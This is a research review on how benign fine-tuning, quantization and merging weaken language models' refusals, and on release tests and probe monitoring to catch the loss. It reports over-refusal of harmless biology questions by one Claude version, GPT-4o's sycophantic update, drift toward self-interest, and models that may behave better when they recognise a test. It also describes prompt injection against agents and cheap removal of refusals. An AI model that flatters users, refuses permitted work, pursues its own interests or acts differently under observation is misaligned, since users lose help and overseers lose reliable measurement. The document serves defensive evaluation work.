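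A modifier who becomes a provider would not necessarily have to test refusals. The Commission limits a modifier's duties to documenting the change and the new training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests. The Act presumes that a model carries such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) adds that when original providers modify their own models, the result counts as the same model, so their duties continue. The largest developers therefore have the clearest obligation to keep testing, and they are also the best equipped to do it.

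The Act's separate rules for high-risk uses of AI may eventually cover some deployers, but the EU has postponed them. The Chinese business reporter 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, gives the new dates as December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. For now, a small company that fine-tunes or quantizes an open model has no clear duty under the general-purpose rules to retest the model's refusals.

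### From a lost refusal to a catastrophe

Most harmful answers would lead to limited harm or none. For a lost refusal to contribute to a catastrophe, the model must be capable of something very dangerous, and somebody who wants to misuse it must have access, either directly or by hijacking an agent that runs on it. Every other barrier must then fail as well. In rough terms,

expected number of successful attacks = n × c × u × b

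where n is the number of serious attempts, c is the harmful-compliance rate, u is the chance that the model's help makes the attack possible, and b is the chance that nothing later stops it. Losing refusals raises c. If u is close to zero, the result stays close to zero even when c reaches 100%.

For cyberattacks, u has recently risen. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on the institute's hardest simulated company network, which had strong security and no planted way in. The institute disabled the models' cyber safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

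The attacks were also cheap. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per success. The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. OpenAI gives that rating to models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal.

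These results show what the safeguards block, but they don't show that a real attack would succeed. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. In the formula, the test is strong evidence about u but weak evidence about b. The test also can't show how much of the public product's protection comes from trained refusals and how much from filters.

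OpenAI hosts the Astra models, so nobody can download one and damage its refusals by accident. That protection may be temporary for models this capable. The AI Security Institute found in 2025 that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities, and the gap has since narrowed. With a lag of that length, people could download a similarly capable model by autumn 2027. The institute cautions that its measurements don't predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps. If open models do match them, trained refusals could be the only safeguard left in many copies, and any routine modification could damage them.

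The evidence on biology is more reassuring, though older. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models from mid-2025. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

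In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group (p = 0.759). The models often gave incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. So even with the filters off, the models didn't give most novices the practical skills needed for the tasks.

The study doesn't rule out a meaningful effect. Only nine people finished the core tasks, too few to detect anything but a very large difference. The AI group progressed further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Models have also improved a lot since mid-2025. The result is still a reason to treat biological and digital attacks differently, because someone making a virus has to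 work with cells and equipment, whereas a model that can run commands can carry out much of a cyberattack itself.

Agents can also cause harm without a malicious user. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or email, and an agent that reads the text may follow them using its owner's passwords and permissions. An agent that has lost its refusals is more likely to carry out a harmful instruction, and its owner may never see the exchange. The models in the hospital-robot study were also choosing actions, so failing to refuse meant planning to move a patient or change a machine's settings.

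### Couldn't a determined misuser remove the refusals anyway?

Anyone with some skill can deliberately remove the refusals from an open-weight model, and Toh and Jain put the cost at a few hundred dollars. Accidental loss of safeguards in these models therefore gives serious attackers little that they couldn't already get. A well-funded team planning an attack doesn't need to wait for a careless company to release a derivative that has lost its safeguards.

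Less committed users are a different matter. Suppose each attempt at a harmful request has an independent chance c of getting an answer. The chance of getting at least one answer in k attempts is

1 − (1 − c)ᵏ

If c rises from 2% to 40% in the insurance model, somebody who asks once and gives up becomes 20 times as likely to get an answer. A persistent user who rewords the request 50 times goes from a 64% chance to near certainty, an increase by a factor of about 1.6. These figures for the persistent user assume that attempts are independent. In practice, a model that refuses one wording will often refuse a similar one, but the risk should still rise by a larger factor for the casual user.

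Opportunistic users matter because some harm comes from impulse. An angry person may ask a chatbot how to hurt someone, and may give up if it refuses. Few such people would download a model and retrain it to remove its safeguards. Their requests would rarely lead to a catastrophe, but there could be many of them.

Losing safeguards can also harm people who don't intend any misuse, such as a patient in distress who asks a hospital's chatbot a dangerous question. The risk to them is no smaller because unsafe models are available elsewhere on the internet.

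For closed models, the objection is much weaker. An outsider can't alter the weights of a model that a company keeps on its own servers. Someone could try to weaken the model's refusals through a fine-tuning service, but Toh and Jain note that the provider can detect this and revoke access. A company that damages its own model's refusals may therefore give attackers a model they couldn't have made themselves.

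### Does a public base model already set the floor?

Developers of open models often publish the base model alongside the chat model. Hu and colleagues reported that none of their merged models was less safe than the public base model, though they warned that merging could weaken safeguards and urged thorough safety testing. Someone could go further and argue that even a derivative that has stopped refusing adds little risk, because the public already has a version that never learned to refuse.

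Some models that don't refuse are more useful to an attacker than others, which that argument overlooks. The Gemma mixture described earlier followed instructions far better than its base model, and in Han and Takahashi's audit, Meta's chat model scored 13.49 points higher on general ability than its base model. Skilled attackers could close much of this gap by fine-tuning the base model, so the difference again matters most for people who can't. The existence of a public base model also doesn't protect the users of a trusted service, who would never have chosen that model.

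Closed models usually have no public base version. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders cannot merge such a model, because merging requires its weights, so any floor for the most capable closed systems must come from weaker open models. When a closed model loses its refusals, the additional danger depends on how far its abilities exceed those of models people can already download.

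## Why do regression tests pass a model that has lost its refusals?

The insurance company in the earlier example would have released its damaged model because it checked only how well the model sorted claims. A team that tests much more can still miss the loss of refusals. It might test safety only when quality has dropped, send too few harmful requests, score the replies badly, or test a different version from the one its users get.

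### Quality checks that run first

Grading replies to harmful requests takes time, so a team may check quality first and skip the safety test if quality hasn't dropped. A team that did this would have missed all nine hidden-danger cases in Kadadekar's audit of quantized models.

The shortcut is unreliable because quality and safety do not always rise and fall together. Kadadekar calculated the correlations between 36 pairs of quality and safety measures within each of the six models. Every pair was positively correlated in some models and negatively correlated in others. BERTScore, for example, rose with refusals in three models and fell as refusals rose in the other three.

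Chance alone could produce this result. If quality and safety were unrelated, each correlation would be equally likely to be positive or negative. All six models would then agree only once in 32 tries, and about 35 of the 36 pairings would have mixed signs. Each correlation also rests on only a handful of versions, and Kadadekar treats the signs as a rough screen. The audit gives no reason to think that quality tracks safety, but it also doesn't show that the two move in opposite directions. The nine hidden-danger cases are stronger evidence against the shortcut.

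A team that pools results from several models can also find a link that misleads it. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Model | Version | Quality score | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Original | 60 | 70% |
| Small | Format A | 62 | 60% |
| Small | Format B | 64 | 50% |
| Large | Original | 80 | 95% |
| Large | Format A | 82 | 85% |
| Large | Format B | 84 | 75% |

Across all six rows, quality and refusals have a correlation of +0.74. Within each model, the correlation is −1, because refusals drop by ten points each time quality rises by two. The pooled correlation is positive only because the large model scores higher on both. It might help someone choose between the two models, but it would mislead someone deciding whether to quantize one of them.

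Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Kadadekar describes the audit as a direct instance, which is a little loose because the strict version requires the trend to reverse in every group, and the audited models did not all show the same trend. Either way, a pooled correlation does not justify skipping the safety test on a particular model.

### Too few harmful requests

Suppose a model complies with 2% of harmful requests and an update raises this to 5%. The team sends n requests and blocks the release if the model complies with k or more. If p is the true harmful-compliance rate, the chance of an alarm is

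P(alarm) = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i requests out of n.

| Requests | Alarm at | False alarms (rate still 2%) | Rises caught (rate now 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 failures | 1.5% | 38.4% |
| 500 | 18 failures | 1.3% | 94.4% |

With 100 requests, the team would miss the rise more often than catch it. Lowering the alarm threshold to five failures would catch 56% of such rises, but false alarms would increase to 5%. With 500 requests, the team would catch nearly all such rises without more false alarms.

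A perfect score on 100 requests is also weaker evidence than it looks. A model with a true rate of 2% has a 13% chance of producing no failures at all. For a model with a rate of 5%, the chance is 0.6%. The highest rate that the usual 95% standard leaves open is the one that solves

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 3%. Zero failures in 100 is therefore good evidence that the rate isn't 5%, but it can't separate a model that never complies from one that complies with one request in 50. It also applies only to requests like those on the list.

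A short list of harmful requests is enough to detect a large loss of refusals. The damaged insurance model complied with 40% of harmful requests. A team that sent it 20 such requests and raised an alarm if it complied with three or more would catch the problem 99.6% of the time, with false alarms in fewer than 1% of tests. When a loss that large goes undetected, the likely reason is that nobody sent harmful requests or that the scoring was poor. Smaller changes take longer lists to detect, and they still matter in a popular product, where a rise in compliance from 2% to 5% means 30,000 more harmful answers for every million harmful requests.

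### The same recipe, different results

Retraining a model with the same data and settings can produce a noticeably different level of safety. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained adapters for Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on 14,624 examples from either Dolly or Alpaca. They repeated each run with five random seeds, which fix arbitrary choices during training, and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. Including a further experiment on Llama, they tested 150 checkpoints on the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench.

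The most extreme case was Llama trained for four passes through Dolly, which complied with 73% or 82% of the requests depending on the seed, a gap of about 40 requests. Two teams that each trained one of these versions would report different levels of safety for the same recipe. Some of the gap comes from the test itself, because the models generate text partly at random. When the researchers tested a single checkpoint five times, its score also varied, and fine-tuned models generally varied more than the originals. In response to a racist request, one Llama model criticized the user on one run and wrote racist abuse on another.

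Other settings had less consistent effects:

- Llama complied more often on average at a temperature of 0.7, where chance plays a part in choosing each word, than at zero, where the model always takes the likeliest one. But the ranges overlapped, so a study with one seed could have found the opposite. Mistral showed no clear difference.
- Extra passes through the data either raised harmful compliance or left it at its new, higher level.
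- Training Llama on its own answers to the Dolly and Alpaca questions did far less damage than training it on the original answers. After one pass on the Dolly questions, it was even slightly safer than before. This suggests that the new content weakened the model's safeguards, and that the mechanics of loading it at 4 bits and adding an adapter did little.

The paper calls both models instruction-tuned, but it links to versions that Meta and Mistral publish as base models. If the team used those, the models had few trained refusals to lose. The spread between seeds would still be a reason for caution about measurement, but the rise in harmful compliance would be weaker evidence of lost refusals.

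Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, and the model then complied with harmful requests less often. In 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo had complied more often after fine-tuning. OpenAI's training log mentioned a safety evaluation, and the researchers concluded that the company had added safeguards. Each run cost $17 or $38, so a few repeats are affordable for small models.

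Repeated sampling matters more for individual requests than for the overall rate. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four chat models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using 20 combinations of seed and temperature. Each reply was classed as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance, and between 18% and 28% of the requests, depending on the model, did not get the same verdict every time. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the majority verdict 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at a temperature of 1. Larsen recommends one reply per request at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and up to ten when a test mixes temperatures.

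The figures include some noise from the judge, and the least stable requests were mostly for copyrighted text, where it is debatable whether an answer does harm. Much of this variation would cancel out in an average over 876 requests, but it makes a single refusal weak evidence that the model will refuse the same request again.

### What counts as a refusal?

The simplest way to score a test is to search each reply for phrases such as "I cannot". In Kadadekar's audit, phrase matching and the judge model gave refusal rates 65.45 percentage points apart for one version of Mistral 7B. With a gap that wide, one method must have counted most replies as refusals while the other counted most as answers.

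Fine-tuning and quantization can change how a model words its replies, so the scoring error may not stay constant and cancel out when the model is compared before and after the change. Refusals will seem to have fallen if the new version declines in words that aren't on the list of refusal phrases, and will seem intact if it apologises and then helps anyway.

Judge models are usually better, but they disagree too. Kadadekar's two judges gave the same verdict on 89.9% of replies and disagreed mainly about harmful content that came with disclaimers. Since both were language models, they might make the same mistakes, which only a human reader would notice.

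*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight scoring methods on the same 1,040 replies from Llama models under attack. The measured success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the method. The methods disagreed on only 112 replies, but these included 39 of the 48 that human readers had marked as successful attacks.

A scoring tool can also report a plausible total while missing most of the successes. OpenAI's moderation tool found only 13 of the 48 successes and wrongly flagged 45 other replies, so it counted 58, or 5.6%, which is close to the human figure of 4.6%.

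The cutoff also has a large effect. When one judge scored the replies from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or higher gave a success rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%. Qi and colleagues used the stricter rule in 2023, which supports the earlier suspicion that their harmfulness rates understate how often the models complied.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked judge models against 6,442 human-verified samples and found that, in tests with attacks, they did only slightly better than chance on average. Replies to plain harmful requests should be easier to judge, but a changed model may write in a style that its judge has never been checked on, so a team should have people read at least some of the replies.

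A reply can also fail to refuse without doing harm. In one case from Fraser and colleagues, a user asked for insults to use at a family dinner, and the fine-tuned Llama answered with a mild remark about the economy. The judge counted this as compliance.

### An average can hide a collapse

SORRY-Bench has 44 categories with ten requests in each. If a model went from refusing all ten requests in one category to answering all ten, its overall harmful-compliance rate would rise by only 2.3 percentage points. A team that looked only at the overall rate would probably attribute the increase to chance.

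Relying on one benchmark is risky for the same reason. When Budathoki and colleagues distilled a Llama student in the chat layout, it got about two points worse on AdvBench but nearly 28 points worse on HarmBench.

Averages over models can be just as misleading. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran about 60,000 safety evaluations on six leading models, some using software that splits a question into parts and gives each part to a separate copy of the model. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, this software made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better. An average of the two would have shown almost no change. Gringras also estimated the reliability of a single combined safety score at 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.879, which is too uncertain for a release decision. The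 benchmarks covered bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and over-refusal, so the figures may not carry over to refusals of harmful requests.

Even within one category, gains can offset losses. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 of them, but got different questions right in 128 of those. Singh's data cover ordinary benchmarks, but refusals followed the same pattern in the Mistral model with compressed working memory described earlier.

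In *RADE*, a proposal for evaluating deployed systems, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) add that a tiny average loss can still be serious if it falls on rare, severe cases. They recommend reporting failures by severity as well as by frequency. For refusals, that would mean reporting separate results for requests about weapons and self-harm. Each group would need enough requests to detect a change, and ten is too few.

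### The tested model and the served model

A test result can be correct for the setup tested but not for the one customers use. A team may test a 16-bit model and then ship a 4-bit version. It may test in English when its customers write in Portuguese, or in plain text when the product uses the chat layout. It may also leave out the company's system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation) or an adapter that some customers load. Earlier sections described large changes in refusals from several of these differences.

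The program that runs a model can also change its capability and safety scores. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran identical 16-bit weights in five popular programs and a reference implementation, with the same prompts and hardware. One of the smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.5% on GSM8K in the reference implementation and 61.9% in Ollama, and its vulnerability to adversarial requests varied by 8.9 points between programs. Llama 3.1 8B also lost about ten points on GSM8K in Ollama. These results make it more plausible that software differences caused some of the odd results in Kadadekar's quantization audit.

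Smaller changes to the serving software seem to have much less effect. Servers usually process several requests together in a batch, which can alter the rounding in the model's arithmetic and occasionally change which word it produces. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared replies to the same requests under different batch conditions. In three small models, 0.51% of safety verdicts changed, compared with 0.14% of verdicts on ordinary questions. A manual review then found that only 17 of 63 apparent changes were real, which cut the overall estimate to about 0.16%. Across 15 models, the rate ranged from zero to 2.39%, and changes towards refusal were about twice as common as changes towards compliance.

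*Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) found no loss of safety from speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and the main model checks it. Of the study's 27 comparisons, 25 fell within its tolerance of three points in either direction. The other two were ability tests that showed no difference and failed only on a technicality of the statistical method. A well-designed test can therefore identify harmless changes as well as damaging ones.

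### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of a behaviour change getting past a large company's checks involved sycophancy rather than refusals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that the company finished rolling out on 25 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

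The update had done well on OpenAI's offline tests, and the small group of early users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI's release process included no test for sycophancy, so the company had no measurement to weigh against the good results, and it released the update. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old version the next day. The restoration took about 24 hours.

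OpenAI ran safety tests that could block a release, but these mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. If the update had weakened refusals, those tests might well have caught it. The case shows how a behaviour can deteriorate when no test measures it. Refusals can deteriorate in the same way at a small company that tests only its own task. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) distinguishes failures that no available measurement could reveal from those that a known but missing check would catch, and lost refusals are usually the second kind.

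The update also combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they may have made the model sycophantic. Merging models or stacking adapters can cause the same problem.

### A release test that would catch the loss

A better test sends the same requests to the old and new models, both set up as users will get them. Let b be the number of requests that only the new model answers, and c the number that only the old model answers. With n requests, the change in the harmful-compliance rate and its standard error are

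d = (b − c) / n

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The team decides in advance on a margin m, the largest rise it will accept. It releases the new model only if

d + 1.645 × SE < m

The left side is an upper limit on the true rise, with about 95% confidence. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. An equivalence test also sets a limit in the other direction, which would catch a model that had started to refuse too much. The table uses invented results and a margin of three points.

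| Requests | Only new model answers | Only old model answers | Measured rise | Upper limit | Significant difference? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 1 | 3.0 points | 6.6 points | No | No |
| 500 | 6 | 5 | 0.2 points | 1.3 points | No | Yes |
| 500 | 20 | 5 | 3.0 points | 4.6 points | Yes | No |

The first row shows why "no significant difference" is a bad reason to release a model. The test was too small to detect a difference, and the true rise could be more than six points. Under that rule, a team could pass more easily by testing less. The formula is only approximate with so few disagreements, so a real test should use an exact method.

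*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) compared the two rules in a simulation. It tested an update on 32 categories with 512 examples each, and made one category slightly worse than the tolerance allowed. The rule that blocked only detected harm released the update in 99.7% of trials, while a non-inferiority test released it in 2.6%. But when the researchers applied the stricter rule to real models that recognise handwritten digits, it kept the old model every time because there was too little data to approve the new one.

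Singh gives a formula for how many requests a paired test needs. If the two models disagree on a share q of requests and there is no true change, then

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × q / m²

If two models disagree on 5% of requests, a three-point margin requires about 344 requests and a two-point margin about 773. If they disagree on 10%, both numbers double. Singh presents this as the requirement for a two-sided equivalence test with an 80% chance of passing a sound model, but with these constants the 80% applies only to the one-sided test above. The two-sided test needs 1.282 in place of 0.842, which increases the number of requests by nearly 40%.

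Testers have to choose the margin by judgment, because statistics can't determine how much extra harm is acceptable. If a model starts out giving harmful answers to 2% of requests, a three-point margin would permit a rise to almost 5%, or almost two and a half times as many harmful answers. That may be tolerable for requests to write rude poems but not for requests about weapons, so the most serious categories need tighter margins, which require more test requests.

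An update should have to pass each category's test separately. The confidence level doesn't need to be stricter when there are more categories, because an update that is dangerous in one category still has to pass that category's test, and the chance of this stays at or below 5% regardless of the others. A harmless update does become more likely to fail at least one test as categories are added, so the tests again need more requests.

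The list should include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested three successive versions of Claude Opus on the same 141 biology prompts, five times each. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 were almost indistinguishable. Version 4.7 refused 23 prompts that 4.6 had answered and answered none that 4.6 had refused. The refusal rate for harmless research questions rose from 32.9% to 76.6%. The rate for the riskier group was already 100%, so a list with only risky prompts would have shown no change.

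People should read the replies on which the two models disagree. In the examples above, there are between 5 and 25 such pairs, which would take an afternoon at most to read. Kadadekar's review of the batch results suggests that many apparent changes will turn out to be scoring errors. People should also read a sample of the replies on which the models seem to agree, since the judge may have made the same mistake on both.

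A pass applies only to the checkpoint the team tested, because training with the same recipe and another seed could give a different result. If the new model fails, the team keeps the old one and tests any repaired version on fresh requests, because if it keeps testing candidates on the same list, one will eventually pass by luck. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, a team that tried 100 harmful candidates on the same list released one of them in 97.5% of trials.

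## What monitoring would reveal the loss in a running model?

A release test covers one version of a model in one setup. Afterwards, an engineer may load another adapter or switch to a lower-precision number format, or a supplier may change the model without changing its name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a case where Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same model name. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed between the two tests.

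Ordinary operations software is unlikely to detect a loss of safeguards, because a model that answers a request it should have refused still returns a normal reply, at normal speed, with no error message. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing guide for companies, makes this point about tools that track only errors and response times. Bajaj examined 36 publicly documented failures of deployed AI systems and found that 53% had raised no alarm, though these were failures of many kinds.

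### Why the overall refusal rate is a poor alarm

A company could plot how many requests its model refuses each day. Suppose the model receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. It refuses 98 of the harmful ones and wrongly refuses 0.5% of the harmless ones. Then an update reduces its refusals of harmful requests to 60 a day.

| Daily count | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | about 5,000 | about 5,000 |
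| Harmful requests refused | 98 | 60 |
| All refusals | about 5,098 | about 5,060 |
| Harmful requests answered | 2 | 40 |

The total falls by 38. Chance alone moves the number of harmless refusals by about

√(999,900 × 0.005 × 0.995) ≈ 70

from one day to the next, so nobody would see the drop on a chart. The team would need about three weeks of data for an 80% chance of detecting it, and by then the model would have given about 800 extra harmful answers. Real traffic is noisier still, because people ask different things on different days. If the share of harmless requests refused drifted from 0.50% to 0.51%, that would add 100 refusals and more than hide the loss.

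These traffic figures are invented, and a product that attracts more harmful requests would show a larger drop. The total can also fall sharply because fine-tuning often reduces over-refusal, as it did in the experiment where Llama 3 learned three tasks in a row. If refusals of harmless requests fell from 0.5% to 0.3%, the total would drop by about 2,000. The team would easily notice this, but would probably read it as good news, since customers would be getting more answers. A sudden fall in total refusals is therefore a reason to test the model on harmful requests, even when it looks like an improvement.

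### A daily probe set

A probe set avoids the problem because every request in it is harmful. If the company sends 200 such requests a day, the same update raises failures from about 4 to about 80, while chance changes the count by only about 2. The probes add 0.02% to the day's traffic.

The team also needs an alarm threshold. With a threshold of 12 failures, a healthy model will set off the alarm by chance about once every three and a half years, and the damaged model will set it off on the first day. A smaller loss, such as a rise in the harmful-compliance rate from 2% to 5%, is harder to catch because the count would reach 12 on only about 30% of days.

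These chances apply when each day's run is a fresh sample. If the team sends the same 200 requests every day with the randomness turned off, the results will hardly vary, so false alarms will be rarer. But the team will also keep missing any problem that those requests don't reveal. Replacing some requests each week gives the team a chance to find losses in subjects the original list left out.

Probes sent through a public product test the model and its filters together, so the product could keep passing after the model itself had stopped refusing. When *RefusalBench* sent Anthropic's models 15 requests that any well-trained model should refuse, every refusal came back as a block from the company's content filter. A company that runs its own model can send the probes both through the product and directly to the model, but an outside customer can only send them through the product.

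A team should measure a model's starting refusal rate. Of the 19 models tested on those 15 requests, seven refused only between 9% and 73% of them. If a model normally refuses only 9% of clearly harmful requests, a daily probe set can't reveal much more loss.

Counting failures can also hide changes that cancel out. Abbas and colleagues propose tracking how often a request gets a different kind of outcome from two versions of a system:

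D = share of test requests where outcome(old version) ≠ outcome(new version)

The outcome of each probe might be "answered", "refused" or "passed to a person", and D is the share of probes whose outcome has changed. If a model newly answers 20 of 200 probes and newly refuses 20 others, D is 20%, and the team has 40 replies to read. D stays at zero if the model answers the same requests as before but gives more dangerous answers, so someone still has to score the content of the answers.

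### How small a change can the probes detect?

Kaplan's October 2026 paper treats a probe set as a measuring instrument and works out its precision. The study used two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-9B, the second of which can reason step by step before answering. It fine-tuned them on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. Knowing these shares made it possible to check whether the probe set's readings changed when they should.

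One group of probes contained 35 harmful requests. Two larger groups tested self-interest (whether a model tries to gain resources or influence it doesn't need) and acceptance of human oversight. Every version answered every probe twice. Because both sets of answers came from the same version, any difference between them was noise. For harmful requests, none of the 40 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, as expected from a reliable test.

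Kaplan then calculated the smallest change that the probes would detect 80% of the time:

smallest detectable change = 2.8 × standard error

With the 35 harmful requests, the smallest detectable change was between 11 and 23 percentage points. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of requests, so halving the detectable change takes four times as many. For Llama, the smallest detectable change was 19.6 points. Using 200 requests would reduce it to about 8 points, and detecting a 5-point change would take about 540. If a model almost always refuses, its responses vary less, so smaller changes would be detectable with the same number of requests.

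In the paper's most relevant result for accidental loss, training on correct medical advice alone lowered Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 percentage points. It lowered Qwen's by 31 points with reasoning switched off. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons in advance, so they are weaker evidence than the main results, but they agree with the earlier experiments on benign fine-tuning.

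They also affect how a team should use the method. The paper advises companies to fine-tune twice, with and without any questionable data, and to run the probes on both versions and on the original model. It mainly compares the two fine-tuned versions with each other, to isolate the effect of harmful content. A company worried about accidental loss should first compare both with the original. If harmless training does the damage, both fine-tuned versions will have lost refusals, and comparing them with each other could show no difference.

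Most of the noise came from the models' own randomness. In the self-interest comparisons, the judge (the model that scored the replies) contributed between 2% and 16% of the noise, so adding questions improves precision more than using a better judge does. Kaplan argues that a judge's consistent mistakes also matter little, since they cancel out when the same judge scores the old and new versions. That holds only if the two versions write in similar ways, and the previous section gave reasons to doubt that they do. In a possible example from the study, the simple refuse-or-comply scorer measured a 19-point drop in Llama's refusals, while a second judge, which graded replies from 1 to 7, rated its replies to the same requests 0.46 points better than before. Perhaps many of the new replies neither refused nor gave much help.

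An overall safety score would have hidden the changes. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, training on harmful advice changed the combined score by 2.6 points, well within the noise, while the self-interest score fell by about 18 points. A monitoring dashboard should therefore show refusals of harmful requests separately.

### Reasoning can hide the change

When Qwen reasoned first, most of the effect of its harmful training disappeared from its answers. The table compares each version with one trained only on correct advice. Changes in self-interest are in percentage points, and a larger fall is worse.

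| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest score, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Self-interest score, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful medical answers, reasoning off | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

At a harmful share of 75%, the model would have passed a test with reasoning on and badly failed it with reasoning off, although its weights were identical. After training on correct advice, refusals also fell by 31 points with reasoning off but by only 9 points with reasoning on, a drop too small to distinguish from noise.

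A little reasoning was enough to remove most of the fall in self-interest score. In a separate run at the 75% dose, the score fell 20.9 points with no reasoning and 4.7 points after 256 tokens of it, even though the model was usually cut off before it had finished. One possible reason is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model behaves when it answers directly.

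Companies often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, which could expose a loss that was already in the weights. A team should probe the model at every reasoning setting available to customers, and also with reasoning off. It should also count how often the model runs out of space before answering. The original Qwen almost never did, but the version trained on correct advice ran out at least once on 30% of the probes, and the fully harmful version did on 40%. This count needs no judge and can reveal that a model has changed, but those two rates are too close to distinguish a harmful change from a harmless one.

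Readings of an unchanged model differed by up to about 3 points between servers, so a team should compare each day's result with a baseline from the same setup. Two judges gave the probes an average of 6 out of 7 for how likely they were to come from a test, and a model that recognises a test might behave better than it does with customers. Among the 30 self-interest questions, those that looked most like tests showed neither more nor less drift than the others. This is reassuring about accidental changes, but it is little evidence about a model that hides its behaviour on purpose.

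### Changes in how a model refuses

A model that starts to refuse less often may also begin to refuse in different words. In the audit of quantized models, Kadadekar found that the versions that lost most refusals also tended to lose their stock openings. They used a wider variety of first words and wrote longer refusals. This fits the earlier evidence that refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens of a reply.

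The Refusal Template Stability Index (RTSI) turns this pattern into a score. It uses four features: the share of refusals that begin with the most common opening, the share of openings that are unique, how evenly refusals are spread over the different openings, and the average length of a refusal. For each quantized version, let Δfᵢ be the change in feature i from the original model. Then

RTSI = w₁φ₁(Δf₁) + w₂φ₂(Δf₂) + w₃φ₃(Δf₃) + w₄φ₄(Δf₄)

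where φᵢ rescales the size of the change so that the largest in the study counts as 1 and the smallest as 0. Each weight wᵢ depends on how closely that feature followed the loss of refusals.

Kadadekar treated scores below 0.10 as low risk. That left 23 of the 45 quantized versions in the low-risk group and 22 for direct safety testing. Those 22 included all ten dangerous versions (nine hidden-danger cases and one near miss). At least two of the other 12 had also become less safe, but they had lost quality too.

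Catching all ten is less impressive than it sounds, because Kadadekar used the same 45 versions to set the weights and to test the index. The index still caught all ten when the weights for each version came from the other 44. But the four features and the 0.10 cutoff stayed the same, and they could also have been fitted to these 45 versions. Even without that problem, ten out of ten is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 72%. Kadadekar advises recalibrating the index before using it on other models or software.

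A simpler rule that tracked only the share of unique openings did nearly as well, catching nine of the ten cases. Tracking the fall in the refusal rate caught eight. This is odd because the ten cases were defined by a large fall in refusals, so the rule presumably used a different measure of refusal.

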